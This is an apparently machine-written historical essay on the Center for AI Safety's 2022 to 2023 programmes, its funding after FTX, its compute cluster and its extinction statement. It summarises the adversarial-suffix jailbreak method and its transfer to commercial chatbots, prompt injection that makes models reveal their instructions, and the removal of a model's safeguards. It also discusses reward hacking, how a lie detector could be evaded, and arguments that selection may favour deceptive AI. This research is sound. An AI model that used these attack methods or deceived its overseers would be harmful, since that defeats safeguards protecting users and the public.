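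Holding the workshop online probably made it less valuable to the center. People at a conference wander into a room because the title looks interesting or the talk next door is full, whereas an online meeting a week later depends more on people who already want to attend.

Sharon Li gave the first talk, on what happens when a model is given data unlike its training data, a subject familiar to any machine learning academic. Later talks covered robots that learn from people and ways of editing what a model has learned. Only the last talk, Sam Bowman's "What's the deal with AI safety?", was about AI safety in general. The center's course also started with familiar material and left the unfamiliar part for the end.

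The center wrote in its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, that to its knowledge this was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The claim depends heavily on the word "explicitly". Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, wrote that one of the main aims of an earlier workshop she had co-organized was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its topics included reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, and harmful side effects, both of which the existential-risk community had discussed for years. The organizers' description of the 2022 workshop for the conference website was less explicit than the announcement. It mentions "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not extinction.

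The center offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for analyses of how a paper relates to existential risk. One of the best-paper awards went to four researchers at Oxford, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, for work on side effects in reinforcement learning. A robot that receives a reward for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned vases in the reward. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

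$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{distance between the changed and unchanged world}$$

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. But moving the box is also a change, so with a crude measure of distance the robot may do best by standing still. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, the four investigated specially designed measures that prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task.

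Another award went to *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which reported that malicious users with little skill could make the language model GPT-3 abandon or reveal its developer's instructions. Companies were starting to build products on such models and could use the finding immediately, whatever they thought about extinction. The Oxford paper deals with an older concern of the existential-risk community, so the judges evidently didn't favor work for just one of these audiences.

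Many of the other papers also had little in common. Skalse and Abate challenged the "reward hypothesis", a common assumption in reinforcement learning that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some numerical reward. They proved that some natural tasks don't fit. One example, described in a newsletter issue from the day of the workshop, *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety MLAISU W49*, is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A reward normally depends on what the agent does, but this instruction concerns what it could still do. If Skalse and Abate are right, getting an agent to keep its options open may require something other than a better reward.

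The same newsletter reported a negative result for debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question. In the experiment, reading the arguments did not help people answer better. The program also included a method for training image classifiers when some kinds of picture are much rarer than others. This is respectable machine learning, but its connection with existential risk is not obvious, and the second prize was presumably meant for such papers.

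### What a prize for x-risk analyses can change

To win part of the second $50,000, authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or about ways to reduce it. They could use the x-risk sheet from that summer as a model.

The few days spent on such an analysis could occasionally affect a researcher's next project. Someone who works on detecting unusual inputs might realize that the most worrying case is a system that actively tries to avoid detection, and decide to study that case next. The prize also made it slightly more normal to mention extinction in a technical paper, and a student with a skeptical supervisor could cite the prize money as a reason to do so.

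But authors usually write such an analysis after finishing the research, so it can't make the paper more relevant. A fluent writer can connect nearly any topic with existential risk if rewarded for it. People who were already worried about the risk also had an advantage, and some of the money probably went to authors who needed no persuading.

The biggest limitation is that one award doesn't change who will hire or fund the researcher afterward. A student who wins a few thousand dollars in December still needs papers at the main conferences, where reviewers don't give credit for an x-risk analysis. The center later assumed that the workshop had shifted participants' research only very slightly. It could have checked this by comparing the prizewinners' later papers with those of entrants who narrowly missed a prize, since the two groups should have started out similar.

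### The social

The social was much simpler and took place in person. NeurIPS lists the organizers as Orpheus Lummis, Joshua Clymer and David Krueger, who also spoke at the workshop. They invited anyone who worked on AI safety or was curious about it to a loosely structured meeting in a conference room. Suggested topics ranged from interpretability to government policy, and the organizers encouraged people to arrange one-to-one conversations through the conference's app.

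Attending a social takes a newcomer much less effort than entering a competition. A researcher with half an hour to spare could come in and ask a skeptical question without having written anything. But conversations leave no record, so it is very hard to tell which of them led to a collaboration or a change of research topic.

### Other research prizes

The center didn't limit its prizes to NeurIPS. Its Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page lists awards at another conference in 2022, and it advertised two larger competitions in a special issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, where it also promised a third:

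- **Robustness prizes at ECCV 2022**, a leading conference on computer vision. There were three best-paper awards for work on attacks other than the tiny alterations to pictures that most researchers studied, including visible alterations and kinds of attack that the defender had not foreseen. The center lists this among its past projects.
- **Forecasting, $625,000.** Entrants were to build models that predict world events, such as whether North Korea would launch a certain type of missile before 2023. The center hoped that better forecasts would improve decisions by governments and other institutions. A warm-up round with $100,000 of the money was to end on 10 February 2023.
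- **Moral uncertainty, $100,000.** The task was to build models that recognize when a moral question has no clear answer, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person. The first round was open until 31 May 2023.
- **SafeBench, $500,000.** This was a competition for ideas for new safety benchmarks. It was under way by January 2023, according to *Robustness and Evolution MLAISU W02*.

SafeBench fits Hendrycks's theory of research better than the other competitions do. If a benchmark can direct the work of hundreds of people, paying for a good one should do more than paying for a good entry. The forecasting competition had the largest prize, though forecasting is further from what most people mean by AI safety. Hendrycks had included better decision-making in the agenda under systemic safety, but a model that predicts wars and pandemics well is also more capable in a fairly general way. By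 his test from that summer, this should have counted against the forecasting competition.

Including those for the trojan challenge and the workshop, the prizes with stated amounts total $1.375 million, far more than the center's total spending in 2022, but the center owes the money only if someone wins. The center's list of past projects includes the much smaller trojan challenge but not the forecasting or moral uncertainty competitions. This makes it doubtful that either one ran as planned, although the center may have left them out.

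### Later years

The trojan competition returned to NeurIPS in 2023 with a new track on red-teaming large language models, which means searching for inputs that make them misbehave. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, compared with 70 submitting teams and 1,210 submissions the year before. The release of ChatGPT between the two competitions probably explains part of the increase.

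The center also helped organize socials at ICML and NeurIPS in 2023, each with roughly 300 researchers. In 2024 it held them at ICML and ICLR, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) estimates that these drew 200 or more people in total. SafeBench returned that year with support from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. It offered $250,000 in prizes, half the original amount, divided into three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. By the end of the year, 120 researchers had registered.

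In December 2024 the center ran another workshop at NeurIPS, on the safety of AI agents. The workshop received 51 submissions and accepted 34.

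## November 2022 to early 2023: funding after FTX and the compute cluster

By the end of 2022 the center had offered more in prizes than it spent all year. Most of its money had probably come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Three months later the center opened a compute cluster, a set of linked computers that safety researchers could use for free. It was probably the center's most expensive project so far.

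### FTX's money

The FTX Future Fund had paid for ML Safety Scholars through its regranting program, which gave people outside the fund budgets from which to recommend grants. FTX's total funding for the center was much larger. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX said in a court motion that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments to between May and September.

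The center's revenue for 2022 was $6,660,060, according to Cause IQ. If this includes all of FTX's money, FTX supplied roughly 98 percent of it and everyone else gave about $160,000. That split is somewhat uncertain because the public copy of a charity's tax return omits donors' names. Open Philanthropy also awarded the center $5.16 million that November, and the revenue figure is too small to include both that grant and all of FTX's money.

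But Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from funders' tax filings, lists two 2023 grants from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving. They total $9,185,729, exactly the sum of the November award and another from April 2023. The center therefore most likely received the November money in 2023 and used FTX's money until then.

US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover some of the payments it made in the two years before it failed, including gifts made when it could not cover its debts. Recipients may have to repay the money even if they did nothing wrong. Charities are especially exposed because they gave the company nothing of comparable value in return. At the end of 2022 the center had net assets of $5,843,300, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) — Net Assets*. If these came mostly from FTX,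 repaying all $6.5 million would have left the center about $660,000 in debt, before counting any new grants.

Other safety groups had the same worry. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reported that people at groups with FTX funding feared having to return it, and that the Future Fund had set aside $30 million for AI safety. The collapse also ended these groups' hopes of getting more money from FTX.

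On 25 October 2023, FTX's new managers asked the court for a subpoena to obtain the center's records of the payments and any related contracts. According to PYMNTS, they said the center had rejected an earlier request. The subpoena would not require the center to repay anything, but Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the managers were looking at whether they could recover the money.

FTX's bankruptcy estate generally had until November 2024 to sue grant recipients, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post for those recipients. Recipients could also settle or agree to extend the deadline. *BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that one recipient, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all its FTX money. It is unclear whether the center repaid any of the money it received.

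### What Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the center's main funder after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes the first of four grants. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* cover the next two, and Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reproduces the notice of the last.

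| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | The philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | An "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations |

The first three grants total $10.6 million, about thirteen times what the center spent in 2022. The dates don't show whether Open Philanthropy made the November grant to rescue the center after FTX failed. The February grant covered prizes at a conference held the previous year, so Open Philanthropy's award dates can fall well after its decisions. It may have been planning the November grant before FTX failed.

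The notice of the exit grant gives no reason for ending the support. Other donors had begun to appear by then. Grantable lists about $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation over 2023 and 2024, and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. The OpenAI gift is a small part of the center's income, but it comes from one of the companies whose products the center tests and criticizes.

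### Why academics lacked the hardware

The center explained on its page about the cluster that useful safety research often requires the latest models, which are expensive and awkward to run, so many researchers outside AI companies can't do it.

Most of the difficulty comes from memory. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each usually takes two bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 14 gigabytes. In 2023 an expensive gaming card had up to 24 gigabytes, so a student could at least run such a model at home.

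Training needs much more memory because, for every parameter, the computer also has to store the direction in which to change it, running averages of earlier changes and a more precise copy of the parameter itself. With Adam, the usual training method, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to the sizes of Llama 2, a model family Meta released in July 2023. The last column assumes processors with 80 gigabytes each, like the center's.

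| Parameters | Memory to run the model | Memory to train it | Processors needed to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB | 2 |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 208 GB | 3 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |

These are minimums, because the text being processed also takes up memory. There are shortcuts, such as training only a small set of added parameters, but they don't suit every experiment.

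In 2020 Nvidia, which makes the processors, launched a $199,000 machine containing eight of an earlier version with half the memory. Training the largest Llama 2 would have taken at least four of these machines, or about $800,000 at that price. An assistant professor in the United States might have a grant of roughly $500,000 to last five years, most of it for students' salaries.

Academics could pay OpenAI to use its models over the internet, which was enough for some studies. But they could not look inside those models or calculate how a small change in the input would affect the answer, as many attacks require. For that, they needed models whose parameters they could download and computers that could hold them. The center opened its cluster in February 2023. Meta happened to announce the first Llama models the same month, giving academics much better models to run on it.

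### What the machines could do

The cluster has 32 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 processors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. That makes 256 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The machines are in Oracle's cloud and have 870 terabytes of disk storage in total.

The network matters almost as much as the processors. When several machines train a model together, they repeatedly have to exchange the changes each has calculated. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one set of changes is about 14 gigabytes. Sending it takes at least 0.07 seconds at the cluster's speed of 1,600 gigabits a second, but nearly two minutes on an ordinary office network of one gigabit a second. Training requires many thousands of these exchanges, so a university could not get the same result by connecting a few dozen students' gaming computers.

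An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. The whole cluster could then perform this many operations in a day:

$$256 \times 312 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{21}$$

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every word or piece of a word in the training text. Two of these are for making a prediction and four for working out how to change the parameter afterward. For 7 billion parameters and a trillion word pieces, that comes to

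$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{22}$$

The cluster would need about 15 days to train a model of this size on this much text. Meta trained the smallest of the first Llama models with the same size and amount of text, and reported using about 82,000 processor-hours on the same type of processor. That is a little over 13 days on 256 processors, so the estimate is roughly right. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, required about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would take the cluster nearly four months.

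But an outside user was unlikely to get the whole cluster for two weeks. By November 2023 the center had accepted 63 projects. If all had run at once, each would have had about four processors, on which the same training run would take 2.7 years.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on another 10 million word pieces would take four processors about 14 minutes. The cluster was therefore well suited to studying and modifying models that companies had already built, but not to building large new ones. This limitation suited the center, which didn't want to advance general capabilities.

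The cluster was still expensive for a small nonprofit. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, renting 256 processors for a year would cost about $4.5 million. The center may well have negotiated a lower price, but even half that amount would be far more than its total spending in 2022.

### Who could use it

The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited, though it invited others to apply. This fits the 2022 essays' emphasis on professors who would train students, whereas a student given free computing may leave for a company the next year.

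The center's page lists the positions of sixteen professors it supported, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Tübingen. Nine were assistant professors, the most junior rank. Assistant professors were probably a good choice because they seldom have much equipment of their own and are still deciding what to work on.

The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets fairly strict limits on the subject of the research and loose limits on almost everything else. The center had to approve each project beforehand, and its staff could suspend anyone who used the machines for something else. The lead researcher could add up to four collaborators at first. Approved projects could use any number of processors and total hours, but no job could run for more than 48 hours without special permission. The scheduling software gave lower priority to very large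 jobs and to groups that had recently used more than their share. People in training programs and other early-career researchers could get more limited access, on a few of the machines.

The center referred applicants to the 2021 agenda and its safety course for suitable topics, and would consider others if applicants explained why they mattered for ML safety. It was especially keen on transparency and the robustness of language models. Its interest in transparency is a little surprising, since transparency had come last in Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 ratings. A possible reason for the change is that academics with a downloadable model and enough memory can study its inner workings as well as a company can, which isn't true of many other safety problems.

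The center excluded research that improves general capabilities, including research that improves safety only by doing so. This is close to the stricter of the two standards that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed in June 2022. The cluster gave the center a way to enforce it, because researchers needed the staff's approval to use the free processors, whereas filling in the x-risk sheet was voluntary.

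Choosing projects was difficult because the staff had to judge them before the work was done. Some of the projects they supported are also open to question. VisualWebArena, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites, is among the papers the center lists. Measuring an ability isn't the same as improving it, and society has good reasons to want such measurements. But Hendrycks had argued at length that researchers work toward whatever a good benchmark measures, and VisualWebArena measures how capable an agent is.

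The center reviewed projects in early February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Researchers could ask for access until the next review or the one after it, and had to report on their progress each time. When they applied for more, the center considered what they had already produced. This was a sensible way to keep people from holding on to machines they weren't using, and it fit the academic calendar. It also favored work that produced a paper within eight months, so it did little for students who already couldn't risk a long, uncertain project.

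### Some of the research

The best-known study on the center's list is a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Nicholas Carlini, Zico Kolter and others, who found a way to make chatbots answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. The method adds a string of strange-looking text to the end of a request. A program searches for the string s that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is":

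$$\max_{s}\ \log P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{request},\ s)$$

Once the model has started that way, it tends to continue with the answer. Attacks on image classifiers use the same idea, but they can change a picture very slightly, which isn't possible with a word. The program therefore calculates which replacements look promising for each piece of the string, tries several hundred, keeps the best and repeats.

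The search requires a model's parameters, so the researchers ran it on open models. They then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots, whose parameters they could not see, and some still worked. The Center for AI Safety reported successes against GPT-4, Claude and Bard, including getting instructions for building a bomb, although the attack worked far less often on Claude than on OpenAI's models.

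The engineer who reviewed the safety course had doubted that research on image classifiers would help with more powerful systems. In this case the basic idea carried over to language models very well, at least for attacks. The center also credited the study with creating the field of automatic attacks on large language models. That seems overstated, since researchers had published automatic attacks on smaller language models by 2019.

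Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and others found that a language model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a made-up person composed a made-up piece of music. When asked who composed the piece, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time.

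This fact about how language models learn is useful for predicting their behavior, but it is less directly related to safety than the attack on chatbots. The obvious next step for a developer is to fix the weakness, which would make models more capable in general. The center's rules would probably have excluded a project to do that, but the center could not stop someone else from reading the paper and doing it.

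Evans also worked with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Jan Brauner and others on a lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, the user asks the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and feeds its answers into a simple statistical classifier, which estimates whether the model was lying. The center described the detector as highly accurate and surprisingly general. In most of the tests, though, people had told or trained the models to lie. A system that deceived people without being told or trained to might answer the extra questions differently, and one with information about the test might answer them the same way an honest system would.

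Other projects were closer to computer security. David Wagner, a professor at Berkeley, was on two of these teams. One worked on detecting malicious Android apps, and the other assembled a large collection of flawed computer code for training software to find such flaws. Both projects fit the agenda's category of systemic safety, and the center defined safety research broadly enough to give them access to the cluster.

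### How much difference free computing made

By November 2023 around 200 people had used the cluster and produced 32 papers. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives 36 for the year, but that includes papers still under review. A year later the Center for AI Safety reported about 350 researchers, 109 papers and more than 4,000 citations in all.

That is an average of nearly 40 citations per paper, which is good for papers so recent. But the attack on chatbots alone probably accounts for a large part of the total, so the average may be a poor guide to how often a typical paper was cited. The center's own researchers also used the cluster. Hendrycks is an author of eight of the fifty or so papers on the center's list, so not all of this research came from people the center had won over.

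The center also surveyed the cluster's users. Of the labs that responded, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it had significantly sped up their work. The center did not say how many labs responded. Those that did had an incentive to report a benefit, because the center would soon decide whether to renew their access.

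The phrase "in its current scope" is also vague. Without the cluster, a lab that tested its method on a model with 70 billion parameters might have used one with 7 billion and reached the same conclusion. In another study on the center's list, Pranav Gade, Jeffrey Ladish and others removed the safeguards from a Llama 2 model, so that it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. They stressed that this cost only a few hundred dollars. The project probably used more computing than that, since finding a method that works usually takes many failed attempts, but it's hard to believe that nobody else would have paid for it. Some of the fine-tuning in the reversal curse study involved GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's machines, so that part didn't need the cluster.

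The survey covered the size and speed of projects, but the center's larger aim was to change what academics work on, and there is less reason to think the cluster did that. Evans and Ladish were already working on AI safety, and David Krueger of Cambridge, another user, had helped organize the social at NeurIPS. Wagner had studied computer security for decades, and Dawn Song had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. Most of these people would surely have worked on something similar without the center's help, perhaps more slowly and with smaller models.

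The effect on topics was probably strongest among people already close to the subject. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers, for example, could use the cluster to start studying attacks on chatbots, which the center especially wanted. But after the release of ChatGPT, many researchers made the same move without free computing, so the center can take credit for only some of the change.

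Free computing can also indirectly fund work outside the approved project. If a professor planned to spend $50,000 on computing for a safety project and the center approves it, the professor can do the same research on the cluster and spend the money on something else, including work that makes models more capable. The center's rules apply only to its own machines. This matters less for a professor who had no money for computing, which is another reason to favor assistant professors over famous ones.

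There were still good reasons to offer the cluster. Faster safety research has some value if powerful AI may arrive soon, and a project on a larger model is more likely to interest the companies that build such models. Unlike a cash grant of the same value, the cluster also came with support staff, who saved researchers a good deal of tedious work by keeping copies of popular models and datasets on the machines and answering technical questions.

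In 2025 the center was accepting new outside applications to use the cluster only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, which had presumably already judged their work. The center's web page still listed 256 processors that year, but a 2026 version lists 80. If that figure is right, the cluster has shrunk by more than two thirds.

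## Spring 2023: from researchers to the general public

In late February 2023, the month the center opened its cluster, Hendrycks spoke at a workshop about research that AI specialists could take up. Three months later, the center put out a press release about human extinction. He and his co-authors had kept the word "extinction" out of their 2021 abstract because they feared it would alienate academics.

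### The February talk

Hendrycks's talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023) mostly repeated the 2021 agenda. He went through robustness, monitoring and alignment, and suggested experiments that people in the room could start immediately. One would study proxy gaming using two models that score an AI system's answers. Researchers treat the first model's scores as the true standard and use them to train the second model, an imperfect copy. They then train a system to get high scores from the copy. If the copy's scores keep rising while the first model's scores fall, the system has learned to exploit the copy's mistakes.

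Hendrycks spoke openly about extreme risks, including bioweapons and a totalitarian government that nobody could ever remove. He recommended his paper with Mazeika as the agenda's "x-risk version for the spicier people". Earlier speakers had raised such dangers, so the audience was not skeptical.

He also reported that the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university research, had approved a $20 million call for proposals on AI safety the day before, after a year of negotiation. This was probably the best result so far of the plan to make safety worth a professor's time. The amount was almost twice what Open Philanthropy gave the center in its first three grants, and the money came from a funder that American computer scientists already knew.

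Answering a question at the end, Hendrycks said that competitive pressures "dominate the analysis for how safe things will actually go". He wanted countries and companies to cooperate instead of racing. A better trojan detector would do little to bring that about. If he was right, the people who most needed persuading were executives, officials and voters, and a workshop at NeurIPS would not reach them.

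### Why natural selection might favor AIs

A month later Hendrycks developed this worry about competition into a long paper. He noted that it was for a wide audience, unlike most of his writing. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes like this:

1. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It happens wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These are called the Lewontin conditions, after the biologist Richard Lewontin.
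2. AI systems will meet all three. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.
3. Selection tends to favor selfish behavior, meaning behavior that helps something spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.
4. The usual sources of altruism in nature won't help humans much. Animals return favors, but a far more capable AI would gain little from ours. They also help their relatives, and AIs are more closely related to each other than to us.
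5. Competition pushes companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI and check them less, so humans become less able to correct the result.
6. The most influential AIs are therefore likely to be selfish, and humanity could lose control of its future.

For example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it.

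Hendrycks appealed to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Let z be 1 for an agent with the weaker rule and 0 for one with the strict rule, so the average of z is the share of agents with the weaker rule. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves. The first term on the right measures selection, and the second measures changes to the trait during copying. Suppose that half the agents have each rule, that strict agents leave 1 copy and the others leave 1.2, and that copies are exact. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the share with the weaker rule rises by 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. After ten rounds it is 86 percent, even if nobody wanted this.

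Hendrycks did not consider the outcome inevitable. He proposed better training goals, an artificial conscience, regulation, and groups of AIs that would jointly resist any AI that tried to dominate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used the argument again that June in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

### The comparison with dogs

Boudry and Friederich raise the most serious objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but point out that dogs do too. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people or keep them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. They argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a minimal sense that includes breeding, but his conclusions hold only if selection is blind, and humans still decide which AI systems to build and release.

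If developers in the example above withdraw a third of the agents with the weaker rule before anyone copies them, agents with that rule leave 0.8 copies on average instead of 1.2. After ten rounds, their share is about 10 percent. Developers can also retrain each new version, which changes the equation's second term. The equation is correct in every case, but no one can use it to predict which traits will spread.

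This objection is strong against the paper's title but weaker against its underlying worry. A company may not be able to see that a model deceives its users the way a breeder can see that a dog bites. Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits that might spread. If customers reward pleasing answers that they can't check, human choice could select for deception. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, which may make the argument circular. Their reply answers the worry about a scheming AI, but a model could learn to flatter people without any selfish goal.

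Boudry and Friederich also concede that an army might breed AI for aggression, and that AIs that copied themselves without human supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry described the collaboration in a post, also called *The Selfish Machine*. Friederich was much more worried about AI than Boudry was, and each had spent years trying to persuade the other.

Their article appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* that Hendrycks was co-editing. An editor of the issue wrote in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that the article showed "serious problems" with the evolutionary argument. The debate was still going in May 2026, when Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* discussed a new paper on the subject by evolutionary biologists and AI researchers.

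### A fellowship for philosophers

The special issue came out of the center's philosophy fellowship, which ran from January to August 2023. In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) offered each fellow $60,000, plus student fees and help with housing. For a dozen fellows, the grants alone would come to $720,000, not much less than the center's total spending in 2022. In return, the center got seven months of full-time work, which a prize or workshop could not buy.

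According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows were supposed to clarify ideas that technical researchers used loosely. Guest speakers included Shelly Kagan, whose book had influenced Hendrycks in high school. Elliott Thornley wrote about how hard it is to design an AI that people can reliably shut down. The center evidently did not require the philosophers to agree with it, since Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built from language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

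The Center for AI Safety reported that by the end of the year the fellows had produced 21 papers and started three workshops at philosophy conferences, and that the special issue had received more than 30 submissions. Those submissions are perhaps the best sign of wider interest, since many must have come from philosophers the center had not paid.

The fellows also addressed the public. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published an opinion piece with ABC News in April. In the week after the extinction statement, Goldstein appeared on the Australian broadcaster SBS, and Nathaniel Sharadin spoke on BBC Radio and Bloomberg Radio. The center listed these appearances alongside the papers as fellowship news.

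### A newsletter and a 22-word statement

In April the center started a weekly newsletter for people with no technical background, separate from its ML Safety Newsletter for researchers. *AI Safety Newsletter #1* began with a poll in which 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. *AI Safety Newsletter #3* explained how competition can lead even developers who care about safety to put it second, which was also a theme of Hendrycks's paper. By the end of 2023 the two newsletters had over 7,500 subscribers. The general one did not stay weekly, and had reached issue 74 by mid-2026.

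On 30 May 2023 the center declared in its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, that reducing the danger that AI will wipe out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. The signers named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philosophers, lawyers, climate scientists and experts on pandemics also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The center now counts more than 700 signers.

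DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement. The center used the introduction to explain that people could find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks.

The sentence was easier to sign because it proposed no policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development two months earlier. Someone who opposed a pause could still agree that the risk of extinction deserved attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later described the aim as establishing a consensus about the risks.

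Politicians responded quickly. British prime minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The White House press secretary, who had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months before, now treated it seriously. The president of the European Commission later quoted the full statement in a speech. In its review of the year, the center credited the statement with making extinction from AI an acceptable subject of public debate. ChatGPT and the March letter must deserve some of that credit, but Sunak's direct response to the statement is clearer evidence of influence than the center has for most of its programs.

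### How far the earlier recruiting helped

The center's press release explains that it verified signatures by e-mail or personal contact, but not how it found the signers or what it told them. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, wrote that the center had convinced major industry players to speak publicly, which doesn't explain how it approached academics. The release and the statement's own page also don't indicate which signers had taken part in the center's programs. Some names do overlap with the Center for AI Safety's longer list of signers:

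| Signer | Connection with the center's work |
|---|---|
| Dawn Song | Helped organize the trojan challenge and the NeurIPS workshop |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Co-wrote the 2021 agenda, helped organize the workshop and spoke to the philosophy fellows |
| Victoria Krakovna | Helped organize the workshop and spoke to the fellows |
| David Krueger | Spoke at the workshop, helped organize the social, used the cluster and spoke to the fellows |
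| Sharon Li | Gave the workshop's first talk |
| Peter Railton | Spoke to the fellows |

These people are a tiny fraction of the signers, and the center is unlikely to have persuaded most of them to care about AI safety. Krakovna had run a safety workshop in 2019, and Song and Steinhardt had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. Railton may have met the fellows after he signed. Li is the most interesting case because she worked on an ordinary machine learning subject, but the organizers may have invited her because she already cared about safety.

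The most valuable academic signatories were probably Hinton and Bengio, and it is very unlikely that a course or prize competition brought in either of them. That spring, Hinton was saying publicly that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. The earlier programs more likely helped by giving the center contacts and some standing among researchers. That would have been useful because some journalists suspected that company leaders had signed for publicity or to influence regulation, and most professors had less to gain.

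The list also includes Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the paper warning that a close association with existential risk may exclude researchers from AI safety. Signers evidently didn't have to think that extinction should define the field. Anyone with the center's attendance records could compare them with the full list to see how many participants signed, though not why.

### Whether the plan had changed

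One reading is that the plan stayed the same and ChatGPT made it possible to discuss openly. Hendrycks had wanted to talk about extinction in 2021 and held back only because of his audience. By the spring of 2023, millions of people had used a capable chatbot, and polls showed widespread worry. He told Vincent that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The center also continued its work with academics, with another trojan competition, more conference socials and two more rounds of the safety course.

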